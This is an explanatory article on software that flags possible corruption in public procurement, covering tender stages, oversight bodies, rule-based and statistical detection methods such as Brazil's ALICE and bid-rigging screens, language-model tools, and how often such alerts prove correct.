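# Who oversees the AI systems that watch public officials

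## What is an algorithmic watchdog, and where can it be controlled?

An algorithmic watchdog is software that searches records of public officials' actions and flags cases for a person to check. Many of these systems examine procurement, the buying of goods, services and works by public bodies, usually by inviting bids in a tender. Salazar (2024), in *Red flags in public procurement*, a guide for the non-profit Open Contracting Partnership, puts public buying at about $13 trillion a year, a third of what governments spend. Brazil's ALICE tool looks for problems in tenders. The Dominican Republic's procurement agency checks every purchase against 21 risk indicators as it happens, and Italy's anti-corruption agency computes more than 70 indicators, of which 17 concern procurement. A few systems score individual civil servants instead of contracts.

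The software looks for red flags, or risk indicators, which are measurable features of a contract or a person's record that are more common where there is wrongdoing but do not prove it. If a tender drew only one bid, for example, officials may have scared off the competition, or the district may have only one firm that lays asphalt. When one or more flags are present, the system sends an alert, and somebody has to find out which explanation is right. Salazar allows for three answers: nothing is wrong, the purchase was lawful but poor value, or it was illicit. People supply the software's records and write its rules, and people decide what to do about its alerts. Anyone who wants to control the watchdog can therefore influence either what goes into it or what happens after an alert.

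### How a tender runs

A purchase begins when somebody decides that, for example, the town needs a new road. A contractor who helped to pay for the mayor's campaign may already have influenced that decision. Officials then write a specification, which sets out what the goods or works must be and who may supply them. *Anti-corruption across the public procurement cycle* (Adam 2024), a review for the campaign group Transparency International, describes a common trick at this stage, which is to write requirements so narrow that only one firm can meet them. Officials also choose between an open tender, in which any qualified firm can bid, and a direct award to a firm they pick. The law normally allows direct awards only for small, urgent or otherwise exceptional purchases, which gives a dishonest official a reason to split one large contract into several small ones or to invent an emergency.

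The town then publishes a notice telling firms what it wants and when bids are due. Five days may be enough for a firm that was privately tipped off a month earlier, but too little for its rivals. When firms submit their bids, they can cheat without any official's help by secretly agreeing who will win and at what price. This is called bid rigging, and it often relies on cover bids, which the losers submit only to make the tender look competitive. A committee then evaluates the bids, and a member with a stake in one firm can fault every rival's file for a missing certificate. Finally, the town awards the contract and the parties sign it.

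After the award, amendments may still raise the contract's price or extend its deadline, so a favoured firm can bid low and recover the money later. Adam notes that governments publish much less about this phase than about the tender, which makes wrongdoing harder to detect. *Preventing Corruption in Public Procurement* (2016), a report by the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, warns that guarding a single step may raise the risk at others, and that compliance checks on bidding do not root out political interference in the choice of what to buy. Software that reads only bidding records therefore misses the stages before and after bidding, and may push wrongdoing into them.

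### Who checks the buyers

Four kinds of public body may act on what the software finds, and they answer to different people.

An external audit office is separate from the departments whose spending it checks. The classic statement of its position is *The Lima Declaration* (1977), which INTOSAI, the international federation of national audit offices, adopted in Peru. Under the declaration, such an office sets its own programme of audits, has access to all financial records, and reports publicly each year to parliament or another responsible body. The declaration acknowledges that no state institution can be absolutely independent, because each is part of the state. It therefore requires that the constitution set out how the office's leaders can be removed, and that the office control its own budget.

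An internal control body sits inside the department or government it examines. It can often step in before any money is paid out, but its staff answer to the head of the department. INTOSAI treats that subordination as unavoidable, so it gives external auditors the task of checking whether internal audit works.

Anti-corruption prosecutors investigate officials and firms for crimes such as bribery and take the cases to court, where judges decide on guilt. Prosecutors also have superiors, and countries differ on who appoints the chief prosecutor and whether a justice minister may give instructions. Competition authorities pursue the bidders rather than the officials. Bid rigging is a form of cartel, and in many countries the competition authority can fine the members itself. Courts can review its decisions, and a government or parliament typically appoints its leaders.

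These bodies also differ in what they can force others to do. Canada's Auditor General investigates and reports to the legislature and the public. The OECD's *Fostering trust through a risk-based approach to public procurement* says the office cannot compel anyone to act but is still very influential. Where an audit office cannot issue binding judgments, INTOSAI's remedy is to give it the right to approach an authority that can.

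### One tender, from data entry to sanction

In an invented case, the works director of a town wants a friend's firm to resurface the main road. The tender notice stays open for five days and draws three bids, of €1.98 million, €2.04 million and €2.07 million. The lowest is from the friend, who also arranged the other two. A national watchdog covers every tender of this size.

The chain starts with the clerk who enters the data, because the software has only the town's record of the road contract. To test for a single bid, it needs just the procurement method and the number of bids. To detect that three supposed rivals are working together, it also needs addresses, telephone numbers, shareholders, and the price and date of every bid. The clerk can leave the losers' addresses blank or misdate the notice. Romania's PREVENT system, which searches for conflicts of interest, shows how much of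 the data the watched party may supply. As Adam describes it, the buying body has five days from the opening of the tender to complete an electronic form with details of its own decision-makers and of the bidders, and the software compares these with other national databases. The software cannot check a name that the buyer leaves off the form.

A rule then turns the records into an indicator. Someone has decided how many days make a notice too short, how close two prices must be to look coordinated, and which kinds of purchase to leave out. A rule that marks any notice shorter than seven days flags the road tender, but would no longer do so if an official changed seven to five. Such changes can have good reasons. Salazar advises that an indicator that marks 90% of tenders is probably producing many false positives (alerts on cases that turn out to be in order) and may need adjusting. But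 an outsider who sees only the new threshold cannot tell whether it was changed to fix the indicator or to favour someone. The agency that commissions the rules, the experts who draft them and the contractor who maintains the code can each manipulate the results at this stage, for thousands of tenders at once.

Whoever decides where a watchdog's alerts go can leave out the one office that would act on them. In the Dominican Republic, the system emails each alert to the buying body, with an explanation and advice on what to do next. An honest buyer can then correct the fault before signing, but in the invented town the works director would receive the alert and learn which features had exposed the tender. PREVENT also warns the buyer, but Romania's National Integrity Agency monitors the warnings and can investigate if the conflict remains. Kazakhstan's General Prosecutor's Office has had its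 own tool, which Salazar credits with helping to cancel 505 illegal tenders worth $331 million in 2021.

If the alert does reach an audit office, an auditor decides which alerts to pursue, a step called triage. The auditor may set the road aside because a larger contract looks worse, because the mayor is powerful, because the friend has paid a bribe, or because a superior has asked for cases from towns that the opposition runs. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applied, because in each case they see only that nobody opened the alert.

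If the auditor opens the file, the investigation depends on documents and witnesses. The town can delay handing over papers, or lose them, and a minister can cut the office's budget or have the auditor transferred. Proving that the two higher bids were cover bids requires evidence that the firms were in contact. An audit office that has no power to search premises must therefore persuade a prosecutor or a competition authority to take the case.

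Sanctions come last. A court or agency might cancel the contract, recover the money, fine the firms, dismiss or prosecute the director, or debar the friend's company (exclude it from public contracts for a time). Different bodies usually hold these powers, and each can decline to use them. The OECD reports that only 2 of 427 foreign bribery cases, many of them connected with procurement, led to debarment. Those cases did not start with software alerts, but they had already got further than most alerts will.

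Three kinds of interference act on different links in this chain. Gaming means changing the records that the indicator uses without changing the wrongdoing, as when the friend's two cover bids make a single-bid tender look like a contest of three. A person can do this without knowing anyone inside the system. Capture means that the people the watchdog should be watching, or their allies, control it. It mainly affects the indicator and the alert, for example if the works director's party gets an ally put in charge of the thresholds. Political steering means that those in power use the watchdog to choose whom it examines and whom it spares. It acts mainly on triage and on the investigations and sanctions that follow, so it can work even when every indicator is sound, if auditors open files only from the other side's towns. These categories overlap in practice, since a government that has captured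 the rules can also use them to steer.

### Who guards the guardians?

Somebody could watch the auditors, but that person may be open to the same bribes and threats, and so would need an overseer too. The problem is usually known by a line from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, a Nobel Prize lecture in economics (Hurwicz, 2007), describes it as an infinite regress, in which each level of guardians needs another above it, although the supply of guardians is finite.

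Hurwicz thought the chain of guards watching guards could end. Some guardians are honest and have enough standing to discipline the others. Where elections are free, voters can remove the supervisors of corrupt officials, so the citizens being governed are also the final overseers. Guards can also form a circle in which each watches the next. Hurwicz added the condition that this watching must actually produce honest behaviour, which is demanding because the guards could collude. A few rules need no human guard. Hurwicz's example was a car park device that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit.

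Unlike tyre spikes, watchdog software has thresholds to adjust and a list of recipients, and research on automated government suggests that power moves to the people who control such settings. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how Dutch agencies moved routine decisions from officials to computers. Staff who awarded student grants once had wide discretion, meaning they could decide a case as they saw fit. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for university unaided. As computers gradually took over the work, the key actors became system analysts and software designers, whose choices applied to every applicant. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, added that professionals who still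 enter information into such a system can control its inputs.

Algorithmic watchdogs are only partly comparable to the systems in the Dutch agencies, where the computer often made the decision itself, as it did in 77% of child-benefit cases in 2014. A watchdog refers its cases to people, so discretion lies with those who choose the data, those who write the rules and those who decide how to respond. It may still make inspectors' choices easier to check, because an inspector who used to pick files at will now leaves a list of unopened alerts. This requires somebody to keep the list and let others see it.

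Promoters of the automatic risk indicators that developers added to Prozorro, Ukraine's electronic procurement platform, went much further. At the launch briefing, Victor Nestulia of Transparency International Ukraine said that the system "eliminates the human factor", and the deputy economy minister, Maksym Nefyodov, said that it "cannot be biased against someone", according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *ProZorro launches risk indicators system to monitor tenders automatically*. The OECD's *Digital tools to monitor and predict risks* uses the boldest wording. This April 2019 entry on the organisation's public innovation site describes a monitoring tool that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development helped to develop for Prozorro, and calls the automated indicators "incorruptible" because "there is no room for human interference".

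This claim is partly right. Once somebody has fixed the rule, the software applies it to the mayor's friend and to a stranger alike, and bribing one inspector does not change the formula. Yet the same entry says that the promise depends on proper implementation, that all the risk parameters can be adjusted, that data quality is critical, and that the system's integrity depends on auditors sharing an approach to risk. It also names the bodies in charge, all of which belong to the state whose purchases are being examined. The economy ministry sets the rules, the state procurement agency developed the tools, and the State Audit Service helped to design the monitoring method that it now uses.

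Taking people out of the process also creates risks. *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, acknowledges that an AI system has, in principle, no personal interests to serve, and that automation reduces opportunities for petty bribery. But automation also leaves fewer people to notice faults, so a compromised system could misclassify many cases before anyone realised.

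## How do these systems decide what to flag?

Some of the simplest systems apply a single rule, such as flagging every tender advertised for less than seven days. Others average several such rules into a score, measure how close together the bids are, or learn from past purchases which patterns deserve attention. All of them depend on recorded data, so none can detect a cash bribe unless it also changes the paperwork. Systems that use simple arithmetic are easier for outsiders to check than those that learn from data, because few people can retrain a model.

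### Fixed rules

ALICE, the Brazilian tool that looks for problems in tenders, grew out of a list of 21 common ways that tender notices restrict competition. A regional office of Brazil's Comptroller General (CGU), the federal government's internal control body, circulated the list in 2014 (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, *Alice*, 2022). An auditor had to read the whole notice to spot these restrictions. CGU has about 1,157 auditing staff, and about 500 new notices appear every day. Before ALICE, its auditors examined a notice in advance only if somebody complained or an auditor happened to choose it.

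*ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, says that each morning the software downloads notices and related documents from the federal purchasing portal, the official gazette and the portals of state-owned companies such as Petrobras. It runs tests on them twice a day. Some tests search the text for set patterns of words to find clauses that shut out bidders or descriptions so detailed that they suit one supplier. For example, a rule might look for "site visit" within a few words of "compulsory", since a compulsory visit discourages distant firms. Other tests compare the purchase with 46 government databases, for instance to see whether a supplier appears in the national registers of suspended or punished companies. A price test uses statistics and some machine learning on past government purchases to work out a normal range for an item, given the quantity, place, unit of sale and description,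 and looks for prices outside it.

ALICE then emails the results to its users. For the most critical alerts, it also opens a task in CGU's audit system, and an auditor has to confirm or dismiss the alert. This process takes about eight days from publication of the notice, compared with about 400 days for a conventional CGU audit, so the buyer can still correct the notice before bidding.

In 2025 ALICE had 37 tests, processed about 500 tenders a day and sent reports to more than 900 users in 312 bodies, some of which CGU audits. The counts are approximate, since Borges and colleagues also mention "more than 40" tests. They put the number of databases at about 40. In 2022 Rocha and colleagues counted 40 tests, 23 databases and 447 users, so the tool has grown mainly in users and databases. CGU also reviews the tests and switches off those that perform worst. In 2021 ALICE screened 35,461 purchases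 by bodies within CGU's remit and produced 4,528 alerts, roughly one for every eight purchases. CGU's audit system held a recorded analysis of 646 of those alerts.

A fixed rule finds only what its author thought of. If a notice says that bidders "must inspect the road in person", a search for compulsory site visits misses it. CGU still lists signs of collusion among the tests it hopes to add, so ALICE as Borges and colleagues describe it would probably miss the two cover bids in the invented road tender. ALICE also covers states and municipalities only where they buy through portals it collects from, so it does not cover a town that buys on paper. If a ministry runs a flawless tender for ambulances it does not need, the purchase breaks none of the rules.

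Outsiders can reproduce a fixed rule's results exactly if they know its wording and have the same data. A journalist who looks up a supplier in the register of punished companies, for example, should get the same answer as ALICE. The wording is harder to get. Borges and colleagues' source for the list of tests is a page on CGU's internal network.

### Averaging red flags into one score

Composite scores combine red flags into one number, so auditors don't have to judge from a list of alerts whether one serious flag matters more than three mild ones. The best known is the corruption risk index that the researcher Mihály Fazekas developed with colleagues. It rates each contract from 0 to 1 on several red flags and averages the ratings. Typical flags are a single bid, an unpublished notice, a procedure closed to some firms, a short time to bid, award criteria that leave much to the committee's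 judgement, and an unusually quick or slow decision.

Suppose that the invented town gave half the points in its road tender for "quality", and that its committee chose the friend's firm within a day. A simplified version of the index would then look like this:

| Red flag | Road tender | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Only one bid | Three bids | 0 |
| No public notice | Published | 0 |
| Closed procedure | Open to all firms | 0 |
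| Short time to bid | Five days | 1 |
| Subjective award criteria | Half the points | 0.5 |
| Unusual decision time | One day | 1 |

The values add up to 2.5, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.42. Without the two cover bids, the tender would have had a single bidder and scored 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58. Adding cover bids to the same fraud therefore lowers its score.

A score of 0.42 means that the tender has somewhat less than half of the features on a weighted list, not that there is a 42% chance of corruption. Somebody chose both the features and their weights. If the analyst counted the short notice twice, the score would rise to 0.5. Researchers defend such choices partly by checking that the flags tend to occur together. Goryunova, Baklanov and Ianovski (2021), in *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning*, note that earlier studies found some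 correlation between single bidding and features such as short notices or subjective criteria. But these studies compare one suspicious sign with others, and the signs can share an innocent cause.

The index is therefore more useful for comparing groups of contracts than for judging one. A town may hurry one notice by accident, but hurrying most of them suggests a regular practice. *Corruption Risk in Contracting Markets* (2019) applies a corruption risk indicator in this way. It maps the links between public buyers and winning firms in several European countries to see whether risk is clustered, and whether it is concentrated among the most connected buyers and firms or at the edges of the market.

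A composite score can include only what someone has measured. If a mayor orders an unneeded road to repay a donor but runs the tender properly, the contract scores zero. A contract that the town never publishes gets no score. If only some fields are blank, the analyst must decide whether to skip them or treat the gap as a warning. Composite scores are easy to check, though. Anyone with the published records and the formula can recompute one in a spreadsheet, adjust the weights and see whether the ranking of towns changes.

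### Measuring how bids are spread

Cover bids can leave traces in the prices, but an auditor who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice them. Halvorson (2026) points out in *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* that each rigged tender can look compliant, and that collusion shows up only across many purchases, firms and years. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general looked across highway contracts, using data the agencies already held, and found signs of cover bidding (not convictions) in at least a third of those examined, at a cost of about $1.19 billion.

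Competition authorities use statistics called screens for this purpose. The simplest is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids (a measure of how far they typically lie from their average) divided by their average. Bids of 100, 101 and 102 average 101 and have a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficient is about 1%. Bids of 100, 112 and 125 average 112.3 and have a standard deviation of 12.5, so the coefficient is about 11%.

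Unusually close bids arouse suspicion because bids from competing firms normally vary. The firms have different costs, and each has to guess what the others will do. One may own a quarry nearby, another may have idle crews, and a third may be busy and willing to take the job only at a high price. In a cartel, the firms that have agreed to lose don't need to estimate their own costs. They can add a little to the agreed winner's price, enough to lose without making the bid look absurd. Close bids can also be innocent, for example if all the firms buy asphalt from the same plant and asphalt makes up most of the cost.

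A cartel also has to make sure the right firm wins, so the winning bid tends to be clearly below the losing ones. *Screening for bid rigging in road construction* (Karagök and Müller, 2024), a presentation by the Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO), measures this gap with a relative distance. In one version, the difference between the two lowest bids is divided by the average gap between the losing bids, and a result above 1 is a reason to look closer. In the invented road tender, the bids were €1.98 million, €2.04 million and €2.07 million. The winner was €60,000 below the next firm and the losers were €30,000 apart, so the relative distance is 2. The coefficient of variation is 2.3%. Both numbers look bad for the director's friend, but with three bids the relative distance depends on a single gap between losers, so chance could easily produce a result this high.

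COMCO therefore looks for repetition. It had a good case to learn from in the canton of Ticino, where a cartel rigged every road tender from January 1999 to March 2005 and raised prices by 35% on average. The coefficient of variation was lower in those years than after the cartel ended, and the relative distance was mostly above 1. According to Switzerland's contribution to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022), COMCO then applied thresholds from past investigations to construction tenders in the canton of St. Gallen. It checked whether the suspicious tenders had firms or places in common and found a group of firms from one region. It then studied how these firms bid against each other, and they seemed to be taking turns to win.

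COMCO opened an investigation in 2013 and fined eight firms in 2016. Every firm the screening had picked out was guilty. The screening missed two cartel members because one had no bids in the data and the other had too few. This is unusually strong evidence for a watchdog, since the statistics led to an investigation that ended in sanctions, but it covers only one cartel in one region.

Results elsewhere are more mixed. Aaltio, Buri and colleagues (2023) tested two detection methods on two Nordic asphalt cartels. In both markets, one method correctly rejected the hypothesis that bidding was competitive. The other, which combines screens with machine learning, found a significantly higher probability of collusion during the cartel period in only one market.

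Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, fed the screens for each tender into a neural network, a model that is adjusted to fit labelled examples. The network also uses the screens from similar tenders. If firms A, B and C bid for one road, and A, B and D bid for another, the two tenders share two of four firms, so their similarity is 0.5. The more similar two tenders are, and the closer in time, the more the screens of one affect how the network classifies the other. This helps because a cartel's bids may look unusual in one tender, but its members keep bidding in the same tenders.

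Imhof and colleagues trained the network on some markets and tested it on others. Average accuracy was 91% across eight markets in Switzerland and the Japanese region of Okinawa, and 84% across twelve markets after they added Brazil, Finland, Sweden and others. The network performed poorly on a thirteenth, an American milk market, where rigging had barely changed the spread of the bids. Cartels that include only some of the bidders are also harder to detect, because honest bids from outside the cartel disturb the pattern. In earlier studies, accuracy was 84% for complete cartels and between 61% and 77% for incomplete ones.

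Screens detect agreements among firms, and only those that change prices in a recognisable way. If one firm bribes the committee while its rivals bid honestly, the spread of bids looks normal. A direct award has no losing bids to measure, and bids don't show whether the town needed the road. The simple screens are easy to reproduce from a table of bids, and COMCO chose them partly for that reason. However, Swiss procurement offices often supply bid records on paper, which has kept COMCO from screening systematically. Reproducing the neural network's result also requires the labelled cartels it learned from, the trained model and its settings.

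### Learning from past purchases

Some systems that their makers describe as machine learning consist mostly of rules. Paraguay's procurement agency developed one with the Inter-American Development Bank and Microsoft. *From Fishing to Catching* (de Michele and Cruz Vieyra, 2022) lists its seven red flags. Four concern the limits above which a buyer must use a more competitive procedure. The other three look for suppliers under sanction, payments made before a contract was signed, and payments that exceed the contract's value.

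In one of de Michele and Cruz Vieyra's invented examples, a public body wants to buy fuel for 175 million guaraníes by direct contracting, which the law allows up to about 196 million. The software finds that the same body has already signed a fuel contract for 101 million that year. Together they come to 276 million, so the body should have held a competitive tender, and an official at the procurement agency withholds the purchase. This check is simple arithmetic. De Michele and Cruz Vieyra specify machine learning only for a catalogue of reference prices, which an algorithm builds by scanning past awards for abnormal prices. The catalogue shows, for example, that a buyer has priced an item at less than half the usual level to keep a tender below a limit.

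The description of the pilot gives no accuracy figures. The system recognises similar goods by their catalogue codes, so it would miss fuel entered under the wrong code, purchases made outside the national platform, and fuel orders for vehicles that do not exist. Outsiders are fairly well placed to repeat the calculations, because Paraguay publishes its procurement data, including the history of changes to each purchase since 2010. To repeat the price test, they would also need the catalogue and the algorithm's settings.

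A more ambitious model would learn to recognize corruption from known cases, but few cases are known. *Practices of public procurement and the risk of corrupt behavior* (2021) draws on two lists that Mexico's government has kept since 2013, one of companies caught issuing invoices for fictitious transactions and one of sanctioned suppliers. Such lists give a model examples of wrongdoing, but a firm missing from them may be honest or may not have been caught. If a programmer labels all the missing firms as honest, the model learns not to flag the kinds of wrongdoing that investigators have overlooked.

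Positive-unlabelled learning is meant to avoid this mistake. It needs confirmed examples of only one kind and treats everything else as unknown. Goryunova and colleagues applied it to small Russian purchases from 2014 to 2018, in which firms submitted sealed bids and the lowest bid won. Almost half of these auctions had a single bidder. Since they had no list of corrupt auctions, they used all auctions with two or more bidders, which were presumably fair, as their known examples. They treated the single-bidder auctions as unknown.

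A model first learned to tell the two groups apart, using features such as whether the firm asked for the maximum price, whether it had dealt with the buyer before, and how long it had been active. The next step was to work out how many single-bidder auctions could be fair. Suppose that some pattern appears in 10% of the fair auctions but in only 5% of the single-bidder ones. If 60% of the single-bidder auctions were fair, and fair auctions looked alike everywhere, the pattern would have to appear in at least 6% of them. So no more than half can be fair. In general, the largest possible share is

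α* = the smallest value of f_u(x) / f₊(x)

where f₊(x) is how common pattern x is among the known fair auctions and f_u(x) is how common it is among the unknown ones. The algorithm put this limit at 46% and labelled the other 54% of single-bidder auctions suspicious.

About a quarter of the bids in single-bidder auctions stood out especially clearly. In nearly all of these, the firm asked for exactly the maximum price, as if it knew nobody else would bid. Some of the firms had never dealt with the buyer before, or had existed only briefly and bid in fewer than five auctions, which resembles a shell company set up to take a contract. Others were established suppliers that might be corrupt or might simply be the only firm in the area.

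The 54% depends heavily on the assumption that fair auctions look alike. An honest auction in a Siberian village with one supplier differs from an honest auction in Moscow, and the method may count that difference as suspicious. The method also presumes that an auction with several bidders is fair, which, as Goryunova and colleagues acknowledge, is wrong when somebody arranges cover bids. They also had no proven cases of corruption to test the labels against. Their ranking is a reasonable list of auctions to examine first, but 54% is not an estimate of how many were corrupt. The model also cannot find a bribe that left the bidding unchanged, a purchase made outside the auctions, or a need that an official made up. An outsider could repeat the work, since the auctions are public and Goryunova and colleagues offer their data and code on request, but it would take a trained programmer, while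 the corruption risk index can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

### Reading documents with language models

Much of the important information about a purchase is in its specification, often a PDF file that ordinary database rules cannot use. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn this text into structured data. Kendall and Brouwer's *How Datanomix.pro is using AI to fight fraud and misconduct in Kazakhstan* describes a commercial tool for state auditors that calculates 43 red flags. The tool first applies fixed rules, and then a language model extracts details from the specifications, such as whether "paper" means ordinary A4 or photo paper. Without these details, a price comparison is worthless. In one case the tool found reams priced at $500 that normally cost $5 to $8. By the vendor's own estimate, the tool saves $86 million a year on $22 billion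 of spending.

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), the external audit office that assists Congress, uses language models for a similar comparison. CGU gave it ALICE in 2016, and TCU has since developed a separate system called Alice 360. *ALICE360*, by Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues, explains how the newer system checks for overpricing. An auditor or an automatic nightly run supplies an item, such as a box of twenty paracetamol tablets. The software searches past purchases for descriptions with a similar meaning, even if the wording differs. A language model then discards false matches, such as tablets of a different dose. A statistical test calculates a normal price range from the remaining purchases and shows whether the new price falls outside it. If there are fewer than three comparable purchases, the result is "inconclusive".

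In a pilot covering information technology, medicines and fuel, Mendonça and colleagues measured a precision of 94.1% and an accuracy of 96.7%. Those figures measure how well the system found similar items in a limited sample, not how often its overpricing alerts were right. TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a set of slides about a pilot in eight organisations, gives a "70-75% success rate" without defining success, and gives the same range for converting scanned documents into text. Mendonça and colleagues describe a system that extracts descriptions from the PDFs, but according to the slides the current analysis uses only the short entries in the national procurement portal, which would make it much weaker for complicated goods. There is some field evidence that the system works, as inspectors from the audit court of Mato Grosso do Sul confirmed overpricing it had identified.

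INACIA, another TCU project, starts from complaints that people have already filed (Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues, *INACIA*, 2024). The software extracts the text of the complaint and its attachments, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones, lists the allegations and what the complainant wants. The system then searches the case file, the law and TCU's earlier rulings to judge whether the complaint is admissible and whether the allegations have a legal basis. It also checks whether the matter is urgent, using fixed rules to make that decision. For example, a matter is not urgent if the parties have already signed the contract. The system then drafts a recommendation, which an auditor can accept or reject. A case costs about $10 and takes under 20 minutes, compared with $1,750 and roughly 30 hours for an auditor's review.

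Pereira and colleagues tested INACIA's drafts on 122 closed cases, all about one procurement law, by comparing them with the auditors' recommendations. They used GPT-4 to turn the recommendations in each document into a checklist and look for the same points in the other. The drafts scored 59% on precision, a measure of how well their content matched the auditors', and only about 40% of the auditors' points appeared in them. The same kind of model therefore wrote and scored the drafts, although an auditor who reviewed five examples agreed with the scores. These results suggest that INACIA could help an auditor prepare a case but would often leave out points the auditor considered important.

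Language models can use more of the record than the other methods, but the people under scrutiny wrote much of that record. A model may fail to distinguish a fluent justification for an unnecessary bridge from an honest one. Alice 360 cannot compare purchases that are missing from the portal, and INACIA does not receive cases of fraud that nobody reports, including most cash bribes.

Their output is also the hardest to reproduce. An outsider would need the same documents, instructions and version of the model, and the supplier may alter or withdraw that version. Even with all three, a second run may produce a different answer. Alice 360 partly makes up for this by listing the buyer, date and price of each purchase it used for comparison. A reader who doubts an alert can look up those purchases and judge whether the tablets were the same.

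## How often are the flags right?

Most tenders are in order, so even a watchdog with good tests can send mostly false alerts. Suppose 25 of 500 tenders are seriously irregular, and a test catches 80% of them (20) but wrongly flags 10% of the other 475 (about 48). Auditors then receive about 68 alerts, of which 20 are right. The test's precision, the share of its alerts that are justified, is about 30%.

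Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of tenders that are irregular in the first place. If b is the base rate, s the share of irregular tenders that the test catches, and f the share of sound tenders that it wrongly flags, then

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The table below keeps the same test (s = 80%, f = 10%) and changes only the number of irregular tenders among the 500.

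| Irregular tenders | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 25 | 20 | 48 | 30% |
| 100 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 210 | 168 | 29 | 85% |

A test's precision in a corrupt ministry is therefore a poor guide to its precision in a clean one. By the same formula, if 25 tenders are irregular, catching all of them would raise precision only to 34%, while halving the false flags would raise it to 46%.

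Alerts with a precision of 30% can still be useful. An auditor who opened files at random would find an irregular tender in about one of every 20, compared with one of every three or four when following the alerts. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a check costs and how much harm a missed case does. The test also misses five irregular tenders, which are easy to forget because they trigger no alert.

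Developers often report accuracy instead, which is the share of all the software's decisions that are right, including decisions not to flag. Accuracy in the invented test is nearly 90%, but software that never sent an alert would score 95%, because 475 of the 500 tenders are fine. ALICE, the tool that Brazil's Comptroller General (CGU) uses to screen tenders, had an accuracy of 88% in its test phase and 74% in a later check. An auditor can't work out from either figure how many of the tool's alerts are worth opening.

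### Seventeen alerts

People often quote a false-positive rate of 76.4% for ALICE. The figure comes from *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice* (Dantas and Martins, 2022), a paper for a postgraduate course at the Catholic University of Brasília. The paper covers the 17 alerts that CGU auditors analysed in 2021 for three state-owned companies: Serpro and Dataprev, which run government computer systems, and Telebras, which handles telecommunications. The auditors judged 13 of the alerts false and four justified.

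The false alerts included ones about lift maintenance in São Paulo, LED tubes for an office in Rio de Janeiro, staff meal vouchers and insurance for a satellite in orbit. The justified alerts were about a modular data centre, a software subscription and two purchases of computers.

With only 17 alerts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of false ones would run from about 50% to 93%, even if the alerts had been a random sample. But Dantas and Martins did not choose the three companies at random. They chose them because the data were easy to get and their deadline was near. The list also counts one Serpro tender twice, both times as a false positive, and CGU was still reviewing one of the four "justified" cases in March 2022. Without the duplicate and the open case, 12 of 15 alerts (80%) were false.

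Another reason not to apply the figure to ALICE as a whole is that state-owned companies in Brazil buy under their own law, with different rules from those for ministries. Dantas and Martins think that ALICE's tests need adapting to that law, so the tool may do better on ordinary government tenders. A better estimate should be possible, since CGU's audit system stores the alerts together with what auditors did about them. An estimate from 600 verdicts would have a margin of error of only three or four percentage points, though it could be too high if auditors pick the more promising alerts to analyse.

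The figure's name is also confusing. Statisticians normally use "false-positive rate" for the share of sound tenders that a test wrongly flags, which is f in the formula above. Dantas and Martins calculated the share of alerts that were wrong, so their result corresponds to a precision of 23.5%. The invented test wrongly flags 10% of sound tenders, but 70% of its alerts are wrong.

A justified alert meant that an auditor had found something to correct, mainly overpricing, unexplained estimates or terms that restricted competition. It did not prove corruption. In the three completed cases, the companies changed the notices in time. CGU recorded a financial benefit of R$18.4 million, of which R$16.5 million came from the data centre.

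Even at this precision, the checking seems to have been worthwhile. According to Dantas and Martins, an auditor usually needs up to seven working days per alert, so one person could check all 17 in less than six months. At their assumed monthly salary of R$25,000, that costs about R$140,000. The benefit, if real, is over a hundred times larger, but outsiders cannot easily check it because the law lets state-owned companies keep their estimated prices secret.

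Newer publications do not settle how often the flags are right. *Robot Alice*, a 2024 entry on the OECD's innovation site, presents the developers' view. It reports that ALICE analysed 190,923 purchases in 2023 and that its alerts led to 203 audits, but gives no figure for how many alerts were false.

### Money stopped and money saved

In 2020 ALICE sent 1,276 alerts, according to CGU figures that Dantas and Martins cite. CGU opened 77 preventive audits, about one for every 17 alerts, on tenders worth an estimated R$2.69 billion. Buyers then suspended or cancelled tenders worth R$718 million.

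An auditor may have set an alert aside because it was wrong, because the contract was small, or because there was no time before the bidding, so these figures do not mean that only 6% of the alerts were right. The figures for 2019 suggest that auditors choose well when they act. That year CGU intervened early in 41 tenders, and buyers revoked nine, suspended 15 and adjusted 11. But that success rate of 35 out of 41 reflects the auditors and the software together, because people had already thrown out the weak alerts.

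Brazil's R$718 million is the estimated value of whole contracts, not the amount saved. A town that suspends a tender for a road usually still needs the road. If it corrects the notice, runs the tender again and pays €1.8 million instead of €2 million, it has saved €200,000, less the cost of the delay. If the fault was a missing document, the price may not change. The full value counts as a saving only when the purchase was unnecessary and the buyer cancels it permanently.

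According to CGU's account in the OECD entry, ALICE's alerts led to the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth more than R$9.7 billion between 2019 and 2022. For the same years, CGU counted just over R$1.3 billion as financial benefit, about 13% of the value of those tenders. Even this smaller figure is CGU's own estimate, based on what it thinks would have happened without its intervention.

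There is little evidence of results for Brazil's other tools either. At least 31 anti-corruption tools that used some form of AI were operating there in 2020. Government agencies had built 23 of them, IBM had supplied one to the federal police, and citizens' groups and other outsiders had built seven. Humans supervised all of them. Most developers measured success by accuracy, and there was little information on whether the tools had reduced corruption.

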